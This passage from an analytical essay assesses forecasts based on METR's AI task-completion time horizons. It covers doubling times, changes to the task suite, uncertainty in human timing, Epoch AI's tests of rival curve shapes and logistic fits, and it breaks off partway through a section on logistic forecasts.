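At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so t equals the time horizon h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of 0.86. With that slope, success falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, a 36% chance for a two-hour task and a 23% chance for a four-hour task.

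Success rates also vary a good deal between tasks of similar length, which the 50% figure doesn't show. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new measurements, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

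The last step uses ordinary regression to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which was 212 days in the March 2025 version of the paper, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A later revision added OpenAI's o3, released that April, and gives 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The horizons at 80% success doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

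To calculate the interval, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times with randomly resampled task groups, tasks and attempts. They were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together without changing the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves changed more. But resampling tasks can't show whether growth will continue at the same rate.

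### The forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues estimated that an AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, to mid-2031. The interval is narrow because their data made a doubling time much longer than eight months unlikely. They warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, the sources of most of their uncertainty. They thought that training models to act as agents, and eventually using AI to automate AI research, would be more likely to speed up the trend than slow it. Limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

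METR also gave a faster forecast. Models from 2024 alone implied a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). If the 2024–2025 trend continued, there was about a 50% chance that AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2026 or 2027. METR had little confidence in this forecast because it relied on only seven leading models.

At the time, it was hard to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. METR originally estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023), 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The doubling time was about 18 months between the first two models and 3.6 months between the last two, with an average of 6.9 months over the whole two years. A forecaster who looked at this record in March 2025 could reasonably have treated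 the fast stretch as catching up after a slow one. Six years of data, starting with GPT-2's two-second horizon, also supported the long-run trend.

### The models of 2025 and early 2026

METR changed its tasks while these results were coming in. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, so several models have two horizon estimates.

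The table starts both lines at one hour in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extends them to each later model's release date. Figures are in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 | 98 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
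| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 | 153 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 | 285 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 154 | 313 | – | 394 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 | 430 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |

The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Aigazine reported that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, where an extra penalty term had prevented it from finding the most likely values. This lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

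Every measurement in the table is above the seven-month line. But on the original tasks, the line passes through all four intervals, so no single measurement would have ruled it out. METR could still write in January 2026 that progress over 2025 had been "consistent with historical trends". On the newer tasks, the seven-month line is below four of the five intervals, while the four-month line passes through all five.

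The ratio between two models' horizons is more informative than either horizon alone because the models share most of the error from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that time, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 4.8 hours if it doubled every four. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.8 months. On the newer tasks it doubled every 3.7 months, so the change of task suite explains very little of the forecast's error.

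At the end of November 2025, the case that the forecast had failed depended on one model, Opus 4.5, whose estimate had a very wide interval. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same week, scored 173 minutes on the original tasks. Without Opus 4.5, the best horizon would have doubled every 165 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost exactly the lower edge of the interval that Kwa and colleagues gave. Three months later, Opus 4.6 made the case much stronger. Its central estimate was 12 hours, which the seven-month line doesn't reach until March 2027, more than a year later. Even the bottom of its interval was more than five months ahead of the line.

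METR's published doubling times changed more slowly than this. The table gives them in days, with 95% intervals where METR calculated them. The first row is from the revised paper, and the last figure in that row uses only 2024 models. The February row is from *AGI Progress Journal* and predates the March correction.

| Estimate | All years | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2025 paper | 207 (166–240) | – | 143 |
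| Original tasks, January 2026 | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 197 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, February 2026 | 183 | 123 (100–149) | – |

The forecast was about growth after March 2025, so it should be compared with growth in that period. The 183-day figure for all years is still inside the paper's original interval, but it is a misleading test of the forecast. Most of the models behind it came out before the forecast did, and the oldest ones have a large influence on the slope because they are at the far end of the line.

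Adding the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of the two oldest GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the original ones. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so the estimate depends partly on which ones it happened to add.

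### Mythos Preview and the November 2026 update

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. On the seven-month trend, the best models would have reached 16 hours in June 2027, so METR's tasks stopped being hard enough about a year sooner than its central forecast implied. There is little data after that, since METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a published horizon.

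METR published an update on 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the level of the horizon is less certain than in 2025.

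A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, nearly the same as the 109 days METR had found for models since 2024 on its original tasks. A rough check gives a similar answer. If a work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the best horizon has grown from one hour to 40 in at most 21 months, which is a doubling every 3.9 months or less. The seven-month line gives eight hours for November 2026, which is too low by a factor of five.

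AI will probably reach month-long tasks earlier than forecast, though the outcome isn't known yet. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.1 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in July 2027. Even if growth slowed to the old seven-month rate tomorrow, it would get there in early 2028, before the forecast's 80% interval begins in mid-2028. The outcome would fall inside the interval only if progress became slower than the long-run trend or if the 40-hour figure were a large overestimate.

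Kwa and colleagues deserve credit for predicting exponential growth, though another curve might have done better. The horizon kept growing at least exponentially through a fortyfold increase, when it could plausibly have slowed or hit a ceiling. Their headline growth rate was too slow by almost half, as they had warned it might be. Their faster alternative was closer, but even a 143-day doubling time gives a horizon of only 22 hours for November 2026.

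I don't think the warning fully makes up for what the interval leaves out. Kwa and colleagues said that changes in the trend were a large part of their uncertainty, but they published a range that excluded those changes, and most readers remember the range. An interval that mixed the two growth rates, with even a third of the weight on the faster one, would have started in 2027.

### Live forecasts built on the trend

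Some forecasters expected progress to accelerate much more in 2025 than it did. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on the original tasks. He calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before.

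That was a fair reading of the data he had. The eight-hour horizon arrived with Opus 4.6, only six months after he wrote. Extending his 135-day rate from GPT-5 would have given a 24-hour horizon for November 2026, and his historical rate 10 hours. Both are below a work week, so even the faster rate he observed in mid-2025 was too slow to match what followed.

A month later, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, used METR's trend to predict in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Reaching eight hours by then from GPT-5's horizon requires a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. On METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours nearly five months before his deadline, although the interval around that estimate starts at 5.3 hours.

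Cotra, whose Biological Anchors forecast had underestimated the growth of effective compute, made the most precise forecast of the horizon itself. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. At the time, Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

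Her median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months, between the long-run rate and the recent one. Like Todd in early 2025, she had only partly adjusted her forecast to the faster trend.

By 5 March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, considered her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours was already half her median forecast for December. She did not take the 12 hours literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure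 it.

The November figure of about 40 hours is well above her January median, but it is at the upper edge of the interval she had already abandoned and less than half of her revised guess. The two numbers come from different sets of tasks, and METR may yet measure a stronger model before the year ends, so neither forecast can be given a final score. But the January forecast now looks like an ordinary miss, with a median about three quarters of a doubling too low, and the March revision looks like an overcorrection of more than one doubling. Her revision required a doubling every 3.5 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That rate was realistic, but the starting point may have been too high.

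The width of her interval was reasonable given how much the available growth rates disagreed. Starting from Opus 4.5, the doubling times that METR published two weeks after her forecast give very different horizons for the end of 2026:

| Growth rate used | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | about 120 hours |

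The rate since 2023 on the newer tasks comes closest to the November figure, but nothing known in January identified it as the right one to use. Choosing it now and calling the result a successful backtest would be the selection error described earlier. Six defensible readings of one organisation's data gave forecasts that differed by a factor of six over a single year, and a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours contains only three of them.

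| Forecast | Doubling time assumed | Doubling time realised | Outcome and stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues (2025), long-run trend | 6.8 months | 3.6 to 3.9 months | outside the 95% interval for the rate (5.5 to 7.9 months); month-long tasks still open, probably before the 80% interval |
| Kwa and colleagues (2025), models of 2024 | 4.7 months | 3.6 to 3.9 months | no interval for the rate; date still open |
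| Schrittwieser (2025), eight hours by mid-2026 | about 6 months, implied | 2.5 months, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 across two task suites | no interval; nearly five months early |
| Cotra (January 2026), end of 2026 | 5.7 months, implied by the median | about 4 months to November | about 40 hours, at the upper edge of the 60% interval; year not over |

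## How reliable the time-horizon record is as a yardstick

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, and the time-horizon measurements had become about as uncertain as the forecasts. A good forecast and a moderately bad one can therefore get the same grade. Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, the matching 60% interval covers about 1.6 doublings, while her 60% forecast for the end of the year (15 to 40 hours) covered 1.4.

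Even the low end of the interval is above the seven-month trend. But if we treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon as exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.7 months.

### Too few long tasks

An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and an AI that saturates the task set fails too few. Suppose that all 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 took people exactly 16 hours. On a typical METR curve, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would complete 44% of them. With only 31 tasks, luck could move the observed share to between about 26% and 61%, which correspond to horizons of 5 and 27 hours.

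More attempts at each task would do little to make time-horizon estimates more reliable, because an AI tends to get the same result every time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. An AI's repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

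Adding long tasks makes time-horizon estimates more precise, but the uncertainty soon grows again as models improve. According to METR, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times on the enlarged suite. For Opus 4.6, released a week after the enlarged suite, it was 5.5 times the central estimate.

Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier ones', so the correction lowered the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 removed about 7% of the doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

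### How long the tasks take people

METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. The original suite had fewer than half as many long tasks, but six of them had measured times. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts supplied the times for 29% of tasks across the whole suite because METR had no valid measurements for them.

Even the measured times probably understate how long tasks take. METR averages only successful attempts, but someone who gives up after ten hours would probably have needed longer than the people who finished in eight. The original analysis also treats each average as exact, even when it comes from only a few people.

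In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how these uncertainties affect the horizons and the doubling time. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which alone could put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

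The algebra explains the difference. Let h be the true horizon and c and k constants, and suppose the measured horizon is c·h^k. Then

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ c + k·log₂ h

If k is 1, every horizon is wrong by the same factor c, so the trend line on a log scale moves up or down but its slope stays the same. If horizons double every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

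If k differs from 1, the error changes with task length, and a true doubling time of D appears as D/k. Suppose the recorded human time is correct for a one-hour task but loses another 10% with each doubling in length. METR would then record an eight-hour task as 5.8 hours. Here k is 0.85, and a true doubling time of 4.0 months would appear as 4.7.

ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Because they would finish faster than a typical professional, the long tasks would look shorter than they really are, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart shows. The public data can't test for this bias, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

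The failed attempts affect the growth rate much less. Even in the worst case, with a correction of 28% for an early GPT-4 and 47% for Opus 4.6, the measured growth between the two models would change by only 0.2 doublings out of nearly eight.

METR's measure requires the same 50% success rate at every task length, even though people also fail at tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with human performance instead, and argues that METR's fixed standard probably understates the rate of progress. The resulting horizons depend heavily on which people serve as the comparison. The projected date for human-level performance depends less on that choice, moving from early to late 2026 when a stronger group was used.

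### New software and new tasks

METR replaced both its tasks and the software that runs its tests. It measured five models with the old and new software on the original tasks. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months on the old software and every 3.4 months on the new. Part of that difference is random variation between runs, but it shows roughly how much a measured growth rate can change when the models and tasks stay the same.

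The new tasks had a larger effect. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites and found that one doubling on the original tasks corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This ratio, k in the formula above, accounts for most of the change in METR's estimate of the post-2023 doubling time. Dividing the old estimate of 165 days by 1.21 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found on the new tasks.

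Most of that stretching comes from the two oldest models, both versions of GPT-4 from 2023. In METR's figures for the five models from 2025, one doubling on the original tasks corresponds to only about 1.03 doublings on the new ones. The change of task suite therefore casts doubt mainly on growth rates measured from 2023. Even stretching Kwa and colleagues' whole forecast by the full factor of 1.21 would shorten its doubling time from 6.8 months to 5.6, still well above the 3.6 to 3.9 months that followed.

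Seven models are too few to settle how the two suites relate. Costa calculates that a comparison this small would reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. METR introduced another new set of tasks in November 2026, so a forecaster who joins all the results into one line needs to know how each suite relates to the previous one.

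Costa's audit also found that the public record is poor evidence of what drives the trend. It covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, but only seven have both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon, which is a poor basis for choosing between a trend over time and a trend over compute. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, have no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight systems have one, but none has a METR horizon.

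Costa doesn't criticise METR for producing most of the record, since METR's openness about its errors made much of the audit possible. But a bias in METR's tasks can be detected only if another organisation measures the same models over several years with its own tasks.

### What a doubling means

On METR's chart, going from five minutes to ten minutes counts the same as going from five hours to ten hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. A measure may rise steadily while growth in ability speeds up or slows down.

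METR's method assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, the same for every AI. In a second statistical model, they also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed related tasks to have similar difficulties. They fitted the models to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Both models predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

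The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the suite is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

This can distort a growth rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each doubling in task length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. If AI ability rises by two units a year, the horizon normally doubles every six months. But it would cross the 2-to-30-minute range, which spans 3.9 doublings, in about six months instead of two years. The horizon would seem to speed up and then slow down, even though ability rose steadily throughout.

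Forecasters who calculated a growth rate from the models of 2023 and 2024 were using the part of the scale where horizons are least informative. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, both had horizons in this range. The models used to test the March 2025 forecast had horizons above an hour, where the straight line fits well.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their second model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincide with METR's published horizons, and match them better than the model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. That would make it more useful for checking a growth rate than for checking a forecast about month-long tasks, which depends on the labels. Nguyen and Fithian see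 no reason to assume that the straight line will continue for tasks longer than those in the suite, where difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply.

Forecasts that use the time-horizon record also assume answers to some harder questions, such as whether METR's tasks represent real work and whether human time means the same thing for each task. Outside software, the link between human time and AI success can be weak. METR found a low correlation when it tried video-understanding tasks, and another study found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

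### Judgment

A computer can check most of METR's software tasks. Developers can use the same kind of check to train models by rewarding answers that pass. Epoch AI found accelerating progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that work whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on AI abilities relevant to AI research, including tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

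Models are also improving at judgment-heavy work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Faisal gives a different account, writing that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. METR's grades show improvement, but they can't be converted into a growth rate because nobody knows how large the step between them is. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

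The distinction between a constant bias and a growing one also applies here. Suppose the longest ordinary tasks AI can complete are a thirtieth as long as the longest software tasks it can complete. If that fraction stayed the same, ordinary work would follow the software trend about 20 months later, assuming a doubling every four months. If the fraction kept shrinking, ordinary work would progress more slowly, and dates predicted from the software trend would be too early by a growing margin.

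Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between METR's time horizons and those on real work is growing. He used data OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

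The size of Naam's gap is uncertain because he inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that conversion introduces errors. Horizons at 80% success are less dependable than those at 50%. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately, so a model that improves at long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon. Critics have also objected that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, which would lower the real-work horizons.

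OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and models also appear to do worse on METR's judgment tasks. The software trend is therefore good evidence about software tasks with checkable results. Using its doubling time to forecast when AI will automate research also assumes that judgment improves at the same rate. The closest thing to a test of that assumption so far is four months of data from one company.

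## Testing rival curve shapes on data they had not seen

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to choose which curve to extend. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

### How the test works

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which makes a series of forecasts from successively later dates:

1. Take the earliest results, enough to give each curve at least four or five data points.
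2. Fit each curve to these results and use it to predict all the later ones.
3. Add the next result to the fitting data, then fit and predict again.
4. Continue until the data run out, and average each curve's errors over all the rounds.

The error in each round is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. A curve that misses three later models by 1, 2 and 4 points has an error of √(21/3), or 2.6 points. Epoch AI calculated this error for the next result alone and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

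The study covered four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. In the table of candidate curves, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Growth it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant rate |
| Separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | a jump and a new rate |
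| Broken line | one line, or two with a break between them | a new rate, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | constant doubling time for y − a |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at t₀ |

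For METR's horizon, y is already a logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows doubly exponentially.

None of the eight curves levels off. The separate lines and the broken line could show a slowdown, but the study didn't include a logistic curve, so it couldn't test whether progress was nearing a ceiling.

Epoch AI also checked how much the ranking depended on individual results. It removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series, and ranked the curves again after each removal. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With fewer than 20 observations, a curve could join by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

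### What predicted best

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held in four versions of the data, including one that interpolates daily values between record-setting releases to keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

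A single line best predicted results on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns against assuming the same speed-up for work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A record ECI therefore doesn't guarantee competence at such work, though one round of tests can't show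 how fast models are improving at it.

Part of the acceleration in METR's horizon may also come from its scale of human task times, because leading models in 2024 were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range that Nguyen and Fithian found nearly flat. The ECI doesn't use that scale, so its acceleration needs another explanation.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated when the ECI sped up, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a break between two lines and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024). The record rose about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured a break over a single line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7.

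That whole interval is before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. It is probably that early because the two lines had to meet at the break. If scores jumped in September, connected lines could follow the jump only by bending before it. The April 2026 study let the reasoning line start at a higher level, which suits a jump better.

The acceleration may also have reached different companies at different times. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this for Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 13 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then 22 a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

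Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so simply separating reasoning models from other models doesn't explain Anthropic's timing. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, later. If so, the rate for the whole field depends partly on which company leads, and a line through the records can bend when the leader changes.

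### What a forecaster in mid-2024 could have predicted

The forecasts from separate lines benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation doesn't remove. Each fit used only earlier results, but Epoch AI chose to sort the models by type in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. Nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet.

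The next table repeats the test on a small scale to show when that line became useful. It uses the record scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, starting with GPT-4. Each row is a straight line fitted to the records available by a given date and extended to the release dates of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Records up to | Models in the fit | Points a year | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
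|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | all five | 2.3 | 131 | 133 |
| December 2024 | all seven | 8.4 | 142 | 149 |
| December 2024 | two reasoning models | 23 | 157 | 177 |
| March 2025 | all eight | 10 | 145 | 153 |
| March 2025 | three reasoning models | 14.5 | 150 | 163 |
| Actual score | | | 150 | 162.5 |

The forecast from June 2024 was 19 points too low for GPT-5. In the December forecast, the single line was still 8 points too low, while the reasoning line was 7 points too high because it depended on only two models. In the March 2025 forecast, the reasoning line was almost exactly right, even for a model released more than a year later. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the line was based on only three data points and each score was uncertain by a few points.

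A longer record would have helped the mid-2024 forecaster somewhat. Epoch AI later found that scores had risen by 8 points a year from late 2021, and extending that rate would have put GPT-5 at 139. Models had also improved by 3.5 points in less than four months that spring, and extending that pace would have given 143. But scores had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so the spring gains could easily have looked like catching up after a slow year.

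None of these extrapolations reaches 150. A forecaster who started from 8 points a year and allowed for that rate doubling would have had an upper estimate of 148. In mid-2024, a wider interval would therefore have helped more than a better curve. A real forecaster at that time would have had less information than this test uses, because the ECI did not exist yet.

By 2026, using one line or two made little difference to short-range forecasts. The reasoning line, refitted to records up to March 2026, predicts a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5, and a single line through all the records since GPT-4 predicts 160. Both are inside the 90% interval around its actual score, so this result doesn't show which approach is better. The evidence for separate lines comes mainly from late 2024 and 2025, the same period that suggested the idea.

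### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses the common reply to growth forecasts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of any real process, but it doesn't tell a forecaster when the curve will bend.

Let E be the value of an exponential and K the ceiling of a logistic with the same early growth. The logistic's value y satisfies

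1/y = 1/K + 1/E

When E is a tenth of K, y is only 9% below E. When E equals K, y is half of E and the difference is obvious, but by then growth has already slowed.

Suppose an AI's time horizon is 1 hour in the first year, 4 hours in the second and about 16 hours in the third. A logistic curve has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through three increasing points whose growth is slowing. Writing u for the reciprocal of each measurement, its ceiling is given by

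1/K = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

The result changes enormously with small errors in the last measurement:

| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 28 hours |
| 14 hours | 64 hours |
| 15 hours | 136 hours |
| 16 hours | none, exactly exponential |
| 17 hours | none, faster than exponential |

The intervals around METR's real measurements are much wider than the differences in this table. One reason METR gives for not using a logistic is that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

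More data points would reduce the problem, but outside evidence about the curve's ceiling can help more. In an epidemic, for example, the number of cases can't exceed the population. Lohn and Musser used costs as evidence of a limit when they correctly concluded that training compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months. Nobody has a comparable limit for the length of task an AI can complete.

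### Two logistic forecasts

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the case for a slowdown. The newest model in their data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Their simpler curve is a single logistic in the release date. Its inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest and the curve is at half its ceiling, falls on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic, but its inflection point was far in the future.

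They fitted this curve to the raw horizons, not their logarithms, so recent models get nearly all the weight. For example, a curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at one minute instead of two seconds is off by only about a minute. Their logistic had a typical error of about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. That precision is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 76 minutes when METR (2026) re-estimated it on an enlarged task suite.

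Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

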